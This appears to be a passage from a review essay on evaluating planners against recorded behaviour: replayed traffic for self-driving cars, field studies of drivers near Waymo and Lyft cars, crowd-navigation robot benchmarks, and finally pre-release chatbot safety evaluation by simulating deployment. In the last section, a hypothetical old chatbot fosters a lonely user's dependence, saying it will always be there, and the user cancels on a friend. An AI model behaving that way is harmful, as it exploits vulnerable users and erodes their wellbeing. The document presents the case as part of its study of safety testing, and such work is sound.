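Replay also only partly preserves real behavior. The recorded movements are real, but they no longer form a real encounter once the ego vehicle departs from the recorded car's path. A cyclist who swerved around the recorded car will still swerve when nothing is there. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that replay limits what their benchmark can show about interaction, and they plan to add reactive traffic.

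Their results show why this matters. UniAD succeeded in every scene that involved stopping at a red light, but in only 41% of those where it had to compete with other vehicles. The researchers attribute such differences to the greater skill that interaction demands. But the other vehicles in these scenes never give way, so some of the failures may be the fault of the test. (VAD, for its part, did worse at red lights than among competing vehicles, so difficulty with other drivers can't explain everything.)

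Replay also makes planners easier to compare. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) train their driving model with reactive traffic but test it with replay. They argue that a good result in a reactive test could come from either the driving model or the traffic model, and a tester could not tell which. Replay also keeps scores comparable over time, because every planner faces the same cars. Improving a learned traffic model would make all earlier scores out of date.

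### Training in mixed traffic

Yadav and Meisen also compared what a driving model learns from each kind of traffic. They trained it separately among replayed cars, among cars controlled by a neural network, and among a roughly even mixture of the two. They then tested it on six-second drives in nuScenes scenes. The table shows the percentage of drives with a collision, by how often the model could revise its plan.

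| Time between plans | Trained among replayed cars | Trained among reactive cars | Trained among both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 2.96 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| 3 s | 2.59 | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| 2 s | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2.18 |
| 1.5 s | 2.31 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| 1 s | 2.24 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 s | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.10 |

The mixture did best at the four intermediate settings but not at either extreme, although Yadav and Meisen describe it as the most robust at every setting. It never beat the better of the other two methods by more than 0.1 percentage points. Results for the same method typically varied by at least that much between training runs, so the advantage of mixing is uncertain.

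A model that trains only among replayed cars can learn bad habits, such as waiting for a gap that it could have prompted other drivers to open, because the gap always opens in the recording. Training among reactive cars reduced collisions in the first second of a drive by more than 23% compared with training among replayed cars. But in the last two seconds, the model trained among replayed cars did better. Yadav and Meisen suspect that simulated drivers become passive or drift off course after a few seconds, while the recorded cars, which they call "behavioral anchors", continue to drive as assertively as real people.

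All of these tests took place in replayed traffic. They show that some practice among reactive cars can help a model avoid cars that don't react, but they didn't test whether it also helps among people who do react, which matters more for a car on the road.

Even if simulated drivers reacted exactly as people do in each situation, they would not adapt over time. They would never learn to count on an automated car giving way, however often it did, so evidence about how drivers' habits change has to come from people who have encountered such cars.

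## How real drivers treat automated cars

Waymo's robotaxis record the traffic around them as they drive, and the company has published many short clips of it as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 of these clips for cut-ins, in which a driver changes lanes into the space ahead of another car. They found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. (The second number is larger at least partly because each clip contains only one Waymo car and often many others.)

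The median gap between the rear bumper of the car cutting in and the front bumper of the car behind it was 7.58 meters when the car behind was a Waymo and 9.57 meters when it was human-driven. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the variation among drivers. If one cut-in of each kind were picked at random, the one in front of the Waymo would have the shorter gap about 57% of the time.

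| Gap | In front of the Waymo car | In front of human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

The most extreme cut-ins, with gaps under 5 meters, were rarer in front of the Waymo car. If people were simply bolder around it, these cut-ins should have been more common too. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest the Waymo car brakes so reliably that such short gaps seldom last.

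### Other explanations for the shorter gaps

Cars that cut in front of the Waymo car were typically going 51.7 kilometers per hour, compared with 37.7 for those that cut in front of other cars. People usually leave longer gaps at higher speeds, so this alone should have made the gaps in front of the Waymo car longer. Among cut-ins where the car behind was going between 40 and 65 kilometers per hour, the median gap was 7.51 meters in front of the Waymo car and 9.25 meters in front of other cars, so most of the difference remained.

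That check doesn't cover the difference in speed between the two cars. Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car were typically 6.9 kilometers per hour faster than it was, compared with 3.8 for human-driven cars. Alhuraish and colleagues interpret this as a higher closing speed, but a faster car that merges ahead is pulling away, so its driver needs less room. People may leave shorter gaps in front of the Waymo car because they are overtaking it, and they might do the same to a human who drove as slowly. (The paper is inconsistent here. It also says that the Waymo car was at least as fast as the other car in 91.4% of cases, which contradicts the median.)

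Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* that the Waymo car stays further behind the car ahead than human drivers do. This also affects the result, but it isn't obvious how. A longer gap lets a merging driver leave more room behind, but it also admits drivers who would have found no space in front of a human-driven car.

A more general problem is that the researchers counted only the gaps that people took. Suppose drivers take 20% of 8-meter gaps and 60% of 12-meter gaps, whether the car behind is automated or human-driven. If human-driven cars leave 100 gaps of each length, drivers take 20 short gaps and 60 long ones, and the median is 12 meters. If the automated car leaves 400 short gaps and 100 long ones, drivers take 80 short gaps and 60 long ones, and the median is 8 meters. The medians differ even though drivers respond to both kinds of car in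 the same way. A researcher would also need to know which gaps people turned down.

The program that found the cut-ins may also have made mistakes. It accepted lane changes lasting between 0.5 and 6 seconds, and the median was 0.6 seconds in both groups, although the one example the researchers describe in detail took 2.5 seconds. Because the median is so close to the minimum, many events may be fragments of lane changes or errors in the tracked positions. The smallest distance during a lane change also can't be larger than the gap at its start, yet the median smallest distance in front of the Waymo car is 12.10 meters, which is larger than the median starting gap. Perhaps the researchers measured the two from different points on the cars. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) extracted 7,636 lane changes from the same dataset, but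 they present their work as a demonstration of a method because of inaccuracies in the data.

Measurement errors may explain the odd pattern in the table. The Waymo car presumably measures its own position more accurately than the positions of cars up to 75 meters away. Random errors would spread out the measured gaps in front of human-driven cars, producing more very short and very long ones. But they would not explain the lower median unless they were mostly in one direction.

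### Experiments with labels and driving styles

Experimenters can control both how the automated car drives and what people know about it. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) varied only what people believed about the car in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*. Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet Dutch road near a Toyota Prius, which on some runs had a fake laser scanner on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker. The same professional drove the Prius on every run, at the same speeds as far as possible.

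On each run, the participant waited beside the road as the Prius approached and lowered his hand when he judged that it was no longer safe to pull out in front of it. None of the participants pulled out, but they accepted significantly shorter gaps when the Prius looked automated. They also moved back into the lane closer to the Prius after overtaking it when it looked automated. When they followed the Prius, half kept a longer distance if it looked automated and half kept a shorter one, with no significant difference overall. Soni and colleagues point out that the Prius was behind the participant in the first two maneuvers, so the participant may have expected it to keep a safe distance.

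In *Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers*, Rahmati, Khajeh Hosseini and colleagues (2019) did the opposite, changing how the car drove without telling people. Nine drivers on a Texas test track followed a car that either copied a human driver's recorded speeds or used speeds calculated by a formula for automated driving. The researchers found a significant difference in how people followed, and concluded that the drivers felt more comfortable behind the automated car. Zhang and Talebpour (2024) reused the data, 45 runs with recorded speeds and 44 with calculated speeds, in *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions*. They note that the calculated speeds were generally smoother.

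In the notation p(u | h, a, π), Soni and colleagues changed π, what people believed about the agent's policy, and kept the agent's actions, *a*, nearly the same. Rahmati and colleagues changed *a* without changing people's beliefs, so their drivers may have been reacting only to smoother driving, and might have reacted the same way to a human who drove as smoothly.

In *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020), ten people followed an automated car that was recognizable as automated on some runs and not on others. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) describes a simulator study of 47 people that varied the car's appearance and driving style separately. It also summarizes a 2022 analysis by Wen, Cui and Jian of Waymo data from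 public roads, in which drivers stayed 2.23 seconds behind automated cars and 2.38 seconds behind human-driven ones.

| Study | Drivers | Could they tell the car was automated? | Did it drive differently? | Did people follow it more closely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmati and colleagues | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 | On some runs | Yes | Some did when they could tell, others did the opposite |
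| Soni and colleagues | 18 | Yes, from a false label | No | No |
| Reddy and colleagues | 47 | On some runs | On some runs | No clear difference in the direct comparisons |
| Wen and colleagues | Public traffic | Probably | Yes | Yes, by 0.15 seconds |

Reddy and colleagues fitted the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula in *AETHER*, separately to each drive. They conclude that people kept shorter distances behind automated cars, although no difference in typical following time between any two conditions remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

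Researchers disagree about speed as well as distance. Alhuraish and colleagues cite Wen's analysis as evidence that people drive more erratically behind automated cars, while *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* cites it as evidence that they drive more smoothly. According to Reddy and colleagues, speeds varied more in slow traffic and less in fast traffic, which may explain why the two accounts differ.

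### Trust and biased data

Zhao and colleagues argue that people's reactions to an automated car depend on their trust in the technology, not on how the car drives. When drivers could recognize the automated car, some followed it more closely, some less closely and some about the same. When they couldn't, there was no significant difference. The second finding doesn't fit well with Rahmati and colleagues' results, since their drivers didn't know what they were following either. The two experiments had ten and nine drivers, so the disagreement could be due to chance.

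People's behavior also seems to depend on what they have heard about the car. Before the last three encounters with the "self-driving" Prius, Soni and colleagues told some participants in a note that it drove very safely. The average gap these participants would accept fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds. A negative note had no significant effect, perhaps because participants could see a driver who might take over.

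*In the driver's mind* (2024) reports that people who hadn't been told how an automated car would behave made the same overtaking decisions whether the oncoming car was automated or human-driven. The researchers suggest that the differences in earlier studies came from information the experimenters gave participants. But Soni and colleagues found shorter gaps before they gave out that information, so it explains at most part of their result. Labeling a car as automated may be enough to change how people drive around it if they already have opinions about self-driving cars.

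*Beyond behavioural change*, a 2024 analysis of data from Lyft's automated cars, found that three differences between automated and human-driven cars contributed to the shorter following times behind Lyft's cars: the conditions in which they lead traffic, how much their speed varies, and their driving style. If people stay closer to a car because it rarely brakes suddenly, they are reacting to its driving, and may be using the same response rule they use behind human drivers.

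Average behavior may change without any change in how people respond. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), drivers in a simulator spent less time close behind other vehicles when there were more automated trucks on the road. They followed both cars and trucks as closely as before, but they were behind trucks more often, and people leave more room behind a truck. They were less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead for 28.3% of the time they spent following cars, compared with 13.2% of the time they spent following trucks.

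### A pedestrian and a car that always yields

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Millard-Ball used game theory to study how people might exploit cautious cars. As Alhuraish and colleagues summarize the argument, if an automated car always yields, other road users do best to take the gap every time, so exploitation should become widespread as these cars become more common.

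The table shows a simple version of the game, with invented payoffs. A pedestrian wants to cross in front of an approaching car. The first number in each cell is the pedestrian's payoff and the second is the car's.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, −1 | −100, −20 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

With a human driver, there are two stable outcomes. If the pedestrian is going to cross, the driver does better to yield, and if the driver is going to keep going, the pedestrian does better to wait. The pedestrian therefore has to guess. If *q* is the probability that the car keeps going, the average payoff from crossing is

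(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−100) = 1 − 101q

Waiting has a value of 0, so crossing is worthwhile only if *q* is below 1/101, or about 1%. A pedestrian who thinks 2% of drivers would keep going will wait. If the car always yields, *q* is 0 and the pedestrian should always cross.

A small change in belief can thus reverse what people do. A pedestrian who has just learned that a certain company's cars always stop will step out in front of one, even if it approaches exactly as a human-driven car would. This is adaptation because only π has changed.

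The evidence for these predictions is mixed. Soni and colleagues' participants accepted shorter gaps in front of a car they believed was automated, and even shorter gaps after reading that it was very safe. Soni and colleagues also cite a Dutch video experiment in which cyclists yielded to automated cars more often after reading negative information about them, as predicted if the cyclists think *q* is higher. The shorter median gap in front of the Waymo car is consistent with exploitation, but one would not expect exploitation to lower the share of gaps under 5 meters.

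None of these studies shows pedestrians routinely stepping out in front of automated cars, or exploitation growing as the cars become more common. Chung and colleagues predict the opposite for lane changes. They simulated repeated encounters using payoffs estimated from the Waymo data, and drivers became more cooperative over time whatever the share of automated cars. This too is only a prediction, and it depends on their assumptions about how drivers learn from payoffs.

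### The wrong response rule

A simulated driver can react to the ego vehicle but do so unrealistically. Reddy and colleagues write that most simulations of mixed traffic reuse driver models fitted to traffic without automated cars. They found only two exceptions, both of which assume that people leave a longer gap behind automated cars, in one case 2.4 seconds instead of 1.8. Neither offers data to support this assumption, and most of the measured differences are toward shorter gaps.

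Suppose a developer tests a planner in 1,000 simulated cut-ins, using a traffic model that matches the human-driven cars in Alhuraish and colleagues' data. About 518 of the gaps would be under 10 meters, including 144 under 5 meters. If people treated the planner as they treated the Waymo car, 680 would be under 10 meters, including 91 under 5 meters. The simulation would therefore contain too few fairly close cut-ins and too many extremely close ones. Making all the simulated drivers bolder would add the missing fairly close cut-ins, but it would also add more of the extremely close ones.

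Learned traffic models have the same problem if they don't distinguish automated cars from human-driven ones. About 82% of the cut-ins that Alhuraish and colleagues found were in front of human-driven cars, so a model trained on all of them would mostly learn how people treat human drivers. Training only on cut-ins in front of the automated car would help, but the model would then be specific to the software that car was running when the data was recorded.

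*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* found that human drivers took advantage of Lyft's automated cars more often than Waymo's at junctions where every approach has a stop sign, for instance by speeding up to get through first. When a human driver crossed first, the peak braking the Lyft car needed to avoid a possible collision averaged 0.65 meters per second squared, compared with 0.39 for the Waymo car. The researchers think Lyft's more cautious driving may have encouraged this, although the companies also collected their data in different places. A developer who used Lyft's recordings to predict how people would treat a Waymo car could therefore be wrong, and so could Waymo if it used old recordings to test much more assertive software.

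### Measuring change over time

Alhuraish and colleagues pooled all their clips, so the two-meter difference in front of the Waymo car doesn't show whether people adapted. People may have left shorter gaps from the first day they saw such a car, or they may have learned to over several years.

To find out, a researcher would have to measure the gaps at least twice and compare the change with that for human-driven cars over the same period:

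change specific to automated cars = (A₂ − A₁) − (H₂ − H₁)

Suppose the median gap in front of automated cars fell from 9.0 to 7.6 meters over two years, while the median gap in front of human-driven cars fell from 9.6 to 9.5 meters. The change specific to automated cars would be −1.3 meters. The automated cars would need to use the same software both times, because otherwise people might be reacting to different driving. The roads and traffic would also need to be similar.

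Soni and colleagues found a little evidence of this kind. Over six encounters with the "self-driving" Prius, participants who slowed down behind it before overtaking moved back into the lane progressively closer to it. But the last three encounters came after the notes, and the positive note shortened this distance, so the trend may not be due to experience. They call for studies over longer periods.

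Longer experiments would also need a car that responds to people. The Prius kept to set speeds and the car in Texas followed a prepared speed pattern, so only the people could adjust. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, find that such unresponsive cars are typical of research on how drivers respond to automated cars. Developers of software that does respond to people seldom test it with them for long. In one of the most thorough tests that Scarì and colleagues found, each of 24 participants encountered the software only three times.

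## Robots moving through recorded crowds

Researchers who build robots for sidewalks, shops and hospitals also test them against recordings. *SocNavBench*, by Biswas, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2021), presents a public benchmark for this purpose. A simulated robot has to cross a space while the people in it repeat movements that researchers recorded with no robot present. The 33 episodes last up to a minute each and include 24 to 72 people, with an average of 44. If the robot hits someone, the simulator logs a collision and the person walks on as before.

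Biswas and colleagues assume that people's recorded paths are the ones they prefer, so a good robot would not force anyone to deviate from them. Since the recorded people can't deviate, the benchmark instead measures how close the robot came to them. It uses the distance to the nearest person and the time to collision, which is how long the robot would take to hit somebody if everyone kept their current speed and direction. A robot that follows one meter behind someone at the same speed scores badly on distance but well on time to collision, because it never catches up. The benchmark also measures the length, duration and smoothness of the robot's path.

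The researchers tested three algorithms and a baseline that avoids walls but ignores people. Social Forces models the robot as attracted to its goal and repelled by people. ORCA calculates how two moving parties can avoid each other. SA-CADRL is a neural network trained by trial and error among simulated agents.

| Algorithm | Episodes completed without hitting anyone | Collisions with people | Average time to goal |
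|---|---|---|---|
| Social Forces | 32 of 33 | 1 | 15.9 s |
| ORCA | 24 of 33 | 15 | 22.1 s |
| SA-CADRL | 18 of 33 | 40 | 15.1 s |
| Baseline | 9 of 33 | 64 | 16.1 s |

The paper's text lists 0 collisions for Social Forces and 60 for the baseline. Social Forces took wide detours at nearly full speed, while SA-CADRL headed straight for its goal and dodged people at the last second.

### Who has to step aside

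ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) finds the smallest change in two parties' relative motion that would prevent a collision, and normally has each party make half of that change. If everyone follows this rule, nobody collides. For example, if a robot and a person are walking toward each other and need to move 40 centimeters apart sideways, each moves 20 centimeters.

In a replay, the person doesn't move their 20 centimeters, so a robot that moves only its own 20 will hit them. Biswas and colleagues therefore set the people's share of the avoidance to 0 and the robot's to 1, which makes the robot move the full 40. The change was sensible, but it means the benchmark tested a different algorithm from the one a developer would probably use among people. If a real person moved 20 centimeters and the altered robot moved 40, the gap between them would be wider and the robot's path longer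 than necessary. This may account for some of ORCA's extra time in the table, although Biswas and colleagues attribute it to ORCA reacting late and then backing away from people.

SA-CADRL was also designed for cooperation. Its developers treated navigation as a joint task and trained it among agents that avoid each other. But the trained network has no setting for how much of the avoiding each agent does, and Biswas and colleagues used it unaltered. They think it hit so many people because the crowds differed from those in its training. One difference is that the recorded people couldn't cooperate with the robot, so the gap between ORCA and SA-CADRL may partly reflect the fact that the researchers could adjust ORCA but not SA-CADRL.

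Biswas and colleagues say their main assumption holds on a wide sidewalk or in a large atrium, where people form streams and it is rude for a robot to cut through one. It also suits a hospital laundry robot that should always give way to nurses, patients and wheelchair users. It fails when one person is walking down the middle of a supermarket aisle and a robot comes the other way. The person would normally move over a little, which would be a successful negotiation, but the benchmark would count it as a disturbance.

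A robot tested in a recorded crowd must meet a stricter standard than people apply to each other. The recorded pedestrians had already made room for everyone who was there, but they cannot make room for the robot. A human walker added to the recording would also lose points for coming close to people who would normally have shifted slightly.

### The freezing robot problem

In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described a failure they called the freezing robot problem. In a dense enough crowd, a robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a pointless detour, even though people get through the same crowd without trouble.

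One cause of freezing seems to be uncertainty. The further ahead a robot predicts, the less certain its predictions of where each person will be, until the areas people might occupy cover the whole room. Many researchers therefore tried to predict each person more precisely. But Trautman (2013) shows in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even if it predicts every individual perfectly. For example, people walking shoulder to shoulder force the robot to go around them even when they would let it through.

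The same thing can happen in a corridor. Suppose it is 2.2 meters wide and two people are walking toward the robot side by side, taking up the middle 1.3 meters. That leaves 45 centimeters on each side. The robot is 50 centimeters wide, so it can't pass, even if it can predict the pair's path to the nearest millimeter. But if one of them stepped behind the other and they kept to one side, about 1.5 meters would be free. The robot can get through only if the people make room when they see it coming.

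A robot that predicts each person separately uses p(u | h) where it needs p(u | h, a). Because it leaves out its own action, a, it assumes that people will not respond to it. In a replay, this assumption is true. If the robot waits outside the corridor until the recorded pair have passed, it loses only time. If it enters and counts on them to make room, it hits at least one of them. If it stops halfway, they walk into it, much as replayed cars run into the back of a slow ego vehicle.

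Trautman's solution was to predict the robot and the people together. The model starts with a separate probability for each path and multiplies these for every combination of paths. It then multiplies the result by a factor for each pair of walkers at each moment:

1 − α · exp(−d / 2h²)

Here *d* is the distance between two walkers, *h* sets how much space they like to keep, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. (This *h* is not the history in the response rule.) When α is close to 1, the factor is close to 0 for two walkers in the same place and close to 1 for two who are far apart. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths and follows its own path in that combination.

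This example uses invented numbers for the corridor to illustrate the effect. When the pair and the robot are considered separately, the pair have a 70% chance of walking straight on and a 30% chance of making room, and the robot has an 80% chance of entering and a 20% chance of waiting. The factor is 0.01 for a combination that ends in a collision and 1 for the others.

| Robot | Pair | Product | After the factor |
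|---|---|---|---|
| Enters | Walk straight on | 0.56 | 0.0056 |
| Enters | Make room | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Waits | Walk straight on | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Waits | Make room | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The most probable combination is now that the robot enters and the pair make room. Before the model took the robot into account, it gave the pair a 30% chance of making room. If the robot enters, that chance rises to 0.24 / 0.2456, or about 98%. This increase comes entirely from the assumption that people avoid robots as readily as robots avoid them, which a recording made without a robot can't confirm.

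Trautman, Ma and colleagues therefore tested the idea in a busy cafeteria at Caltech, completing 488 runs over about three months. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013) reports that a planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. The cooperative planner did about as well as a human operator steering the robot remotely, even with nearly one person per square meter.

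The customers were unscripted, but their behavior was not quite natural. Signs on the doors warned them about the robot, and an operator had to stay within a few meters of it, which the researchers think probably influenced the crowd. The robot's appearance also mattered. Customers in a crowd hardly noticed the first version, which had a camera on a pole and a laptop on top. People responded well after the researchers gave it a body roughly the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Recorded customers in a replay could not have responded to that change.

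### Better predictions without better navigation

Robots that don't model cooperation still have to predict where people will go. The simplest method, constant velocity, assumes everyone will keep their current speed and direction. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) compared this method with S-GAN, a neural network that learned from recorded crowds to generate plausible future paths.

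Each predictor ran in the same planner on a robot that balances on a ball, in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 meters. In one condition, three people and the robot crossed the space between its corners, with 20 trials per predictor. The other two conditions involved one person, who walked straight ahead ignoring the robot in one and suddenly turned back in the other, with 10 trials per predictor. The table shows each predictor's displacement error in meters, here for people's positions instead of a car's.

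| Predictor | Three people walking normally | One person ignoring the robot | One person turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| S-GAN, one guess | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| S-GAN, 20 guesses | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

S-GAN with 20 guesses was the most accurate predictor in every condition, but the robot did not navigate significantly better with it. Neither the robot's time to reach its goal nor its smallest distance from people differed reliably between predictors.

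Poddar and colleagues suggest that even the best predictions were too inaccurate for such a small space. They also point out that S-GAN predicts the robot's movements along with everyone else's. When the planner moves the robot differently, the predictions about the people may no longer hold.

The advantage in accuracy may also be smaller than it looks. In their offline and simulated tests, they plot the error of the closest of S-GAN's 20 guesses, but a robot can't know in advance which guess that will be. If they calculated the laboratory figures the same way, the version with one guess is the fairer comparison, and it beat constant velocity only when people walked normally. With 10 or 20 trials per predictor, they could also have missed a modest improvement in navigation.

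The predictors' ranking depended on the test setting. On recorded crowds, neither was consistently better. Among simulated people controlled by ORCA, constant velocity was more accurate, probably because ORCA often moves people in perfectly straight lines. Among real people, S-GAN with 20 guesses ranked first.

In January 2026, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) published a larger study, *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*. They analyzed data from 80 participants, half at the University of Michigan and half at a laboratory in Toulouse. Two people at a time built towers from colored blocks at six small tables around a square of 3.5 by 3.5 meters, while a robot went from table to table, supposedly to monitor their progress. Each pair did this five times for about three and a half minutes, with the robot using a different predictor each time:

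- no prediction, so that the robot ignored people
- a prediction that people would stand still
- constant velocity
- HST, a neural network trained on a recorded crowd
- CoHAN, which assumes that people and robot cooperate

The researchers measured how many tasks the people and the robot completed per second, how directly and smoothly they moved, and how much discomfort and workload participants reported. More accurate prediction was associated with smoother walking but lower productivity, both for the people alone and for the people and robot combined. It was not associated with less reported discomfort or workload.

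Hurrying, rather than good predictions slowing people down, may explain that last result. People who hurry finish more towers and are probably also harder to predict. The analysis accounted for differences between participants, but not for the same person hurrying more in some trials than in others.

The robot that ignored people completed its tasks fastest. People also moved most smoothly around it, and some found it more predictable, but it caused more discomfort than the robot that used HST.

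### Why the two studies differ

Poddar and colleagues found no reliable effect of accuracy on navigation, while Stratton and colleagues found that higher accuracy was associated with lower productivity. The studies measured different things. In the first study, a robot crossed a room once, and the researchers recorded its time and its distance from people. In the second, people had their own work to do and repeatedly needed to reach a table that the robot might be blocking. Stratton and colleagues also had far more data, so they could detect smaller effects.

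The learned predictors also differed in accuracy relative to constant velocity. S-GAN with 20 guesses beat it in the first study, but HST did slightly worse than it in the second. HST's average error was 1.20 meters in Michigan, compared with 1.15 for constant velocity, and 1.09 in Toulouse, compared with 0.93. These errors are larger than S-GAN's at least partly because they cover predictions up to 4.8 seconds ahead, while the robot in the first study planned only one second ahead.

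Both studies suggest that average prediction error is a poor guide to how well a robot will navigate. As with planned paths in driving, errors of the same size can have very different effects. When a person is about to cross the robot's path, a predictor that places them too far back may lead the robot to go first and block their way, while an equally large error forward only makes the robot wait a little longer.

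How a planner uses a prediction also matters. In *Winding Through*, Mavrogiannis, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) used constant-velocity predictions of people's motion in a planner that rewards the robot for getting past people without switching sides. The robot kept significantly farther from people than it did with rival methods and was about as fast, even though constant-velocity prediction does not account for cooperation.

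Stratton and colleagues also measured how much the robot and the people each did to avoid collisions. Their score is positive if someone changes course to avoid a future collision and negative if they steer further into one. In Toulouse, the robot averaged 0.183 toward people, and people averaged 0.024 toward the robot. In Michigan, the figures were 0.032 and −0.041, so on average people there did not cooperate. CoHAN, which assumes people do an equal share of the avoiding, had an average error of 1.51 meters in Michigan and 0.95 meters in Toulouse.

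The Toulouse robot weighed 227 kilograms and the Michigan one less than 25, and the researchers suspect that people found the small one easier to ignore. This remains a guess, because the sites also differed in culture and in the participants' ages. For ORCA, the result means that neither an even split of the avoidance work nor the split in SocNavBench is right everywhere. Assuming that the robot does all the work comes fairly close to what happened in Toulouse, but in Michigan even that slightly overestimated how much people helped.

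### Tests in which people respond

A simulation can let people react to a robot and still be exactly repeatable. In *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024) simulated people with the Social Forces model and added a force that pushes them away from robots. They estimated the strength of this force from recordings of people near a real robot. Treating the robot as just another pedestrian gave an average error of 0.75 meters in predicting people's paths, and the separate force reduced it to 0.59 meters.

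They run every scene twice, once with the robot force and once without it, and measure how much each person's path changes. This measures disturbance directly, whereas SocNavBench has to infer it from how close the robot comes to people. A live trial can't make this comparison because people can't repeat the same moment with and without the robot.

However, the answer depends on how accurate the force is. Agrawal and colleagues estimated the force from people who had changed course near the robot, so it may exaggerate how much people in general avoid robots. They acknowledge that some people ignore a robot and others approach it out of interest, which their model can't represent. They also trained a robot to minimize disturbance and tested it in the same simulation, where it caused the least disturbance in four of five scenarios, although real people might respond differently.

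Simulated people can also yield too readily. Poddar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that among pedestrians simulated with ORCA, a robot that made no attempt to avoid anyone was safer than one that used ORCA, because the pedestrians always got out of its way. In SocNavBench, where the recorded pedestrians never yield, the baseline that ignored people had the most collisions. Ignoring people can therefore look safe or dangerous, depending on whether the people in the test yield.

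In November 2026, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Turin published *RESONATE*, a benchmark with a real robot and real people. They tested eight ways of controlling the robot in eight scenarios, such as overtaking someone in a corridor or turning into a narrow passage as someone comes out. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 320 runs. Thirty volunteers took part in different groupings, and cameras tracked everyone's position to within millimeters.

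The robot reached its goal without a collision in 278 runs. Of the 42 failures, 24 were timeouts and only 7 were collisions with people. In SocNavBench, the three algorithms that took account of people failed a total of 25 times. Of those failures, 22 involved collisions with people and only 2 were timeouts. Real people step aside, which probably explains part of the difference. But the robot in Turin was also limited to half the speed and met at most three people at a time, and most of the control methods were different.

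Some of the timeouts look like freezing. One very cautious controller failed four of its five runs at the narrow turn because it stopped at the corner just as a person appeared. Social Forces, which was nearly perfect in SocNavBench, succeeded in only two of five runs in a room with three people, one of whom was standing still.

Live trials are much harder to repeat exactly. The people in Turin walked slightly differently each time, and five runs are too few to average this out. A controller with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all five runs about one time in three. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Trepella and colleagues found only one significant difference in how participants rated the controllers, and they describe most of the other rankings as tendencies.

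In seven of the scenarios, participants had instructions to treat the robot as another person and change course only to avoid a collision. The instructions made runs somewhat more consistent, but they also dictated some of the behavior a developer might want to observe. The volunteers in Michigan had no such instructions, and they treated the robot differently from how they would presumably have treated a person.

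How people respond to a robot may also depend on how new it is to them. Mavrogiannis and colleagues cite this novelty effect as one reason people's responses to robots are hard to predict. A shopper might stop to look at a robot in its first week and walk past it a month later, and a recording made before the robot arrived contains neither response.

Participants in Stratton and colleagues' study spent about 17 minutes with the moving robot. The researchers varied the order of the predictors so that none always came first. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show how the same people would treat the robot after a month of working beside it.

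## Testing a new chatbot on old conversations

Chatbot developers have far more recorded human behavior than robot researchers do, because every conversation leaves a transcript. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses old ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI announced the method, which it calls deployment simulation, in June 2026.

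The tester picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, the new model receives the conversation up to and including that message, called the conversation prefix, and writes the next reply. Another model grades the reply for misbehavior, such as harassment or lying about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the tester grades a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way to check the forecast.

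Suppose a user tells the old model about a breakup, and it suggests a walk. The user then writes that only the chatbot understands them, and asks whether to stay in and talk to it instead of meeting a friend. The old model replies that it will always be there, so the user cancels on the friend and chats for two more hours. If the tester has the new model answer the user's second message, the prefix consists of both of the user's messages and the advice about the walk. The tester discards the old model's second reply and the two hours of conversation that followed. The new model might encourage the user to see the friend, and the grader would find nothing wrong with that reply, but the tester wouldn't learn whether the user would have gone.

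The test could not sensibly continue with the recording, because the user's next recorded message might thank the chatbot for offering to stay, which the new model never did. Log replay in driving has the same problem whenever the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. Deployment simulation avoids it by stopping after one reply. In the notation p(u | h, a), it takes the recorded prefix as the history *h* and generates the new reply *a*, but does not require the user's next message *u*.

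This is open-loop evaluation, but it avoids the main flaw of displacement error because the grader judges whether the new reply is acceptable, not whether it resembles the old one.

### Forecasts and results

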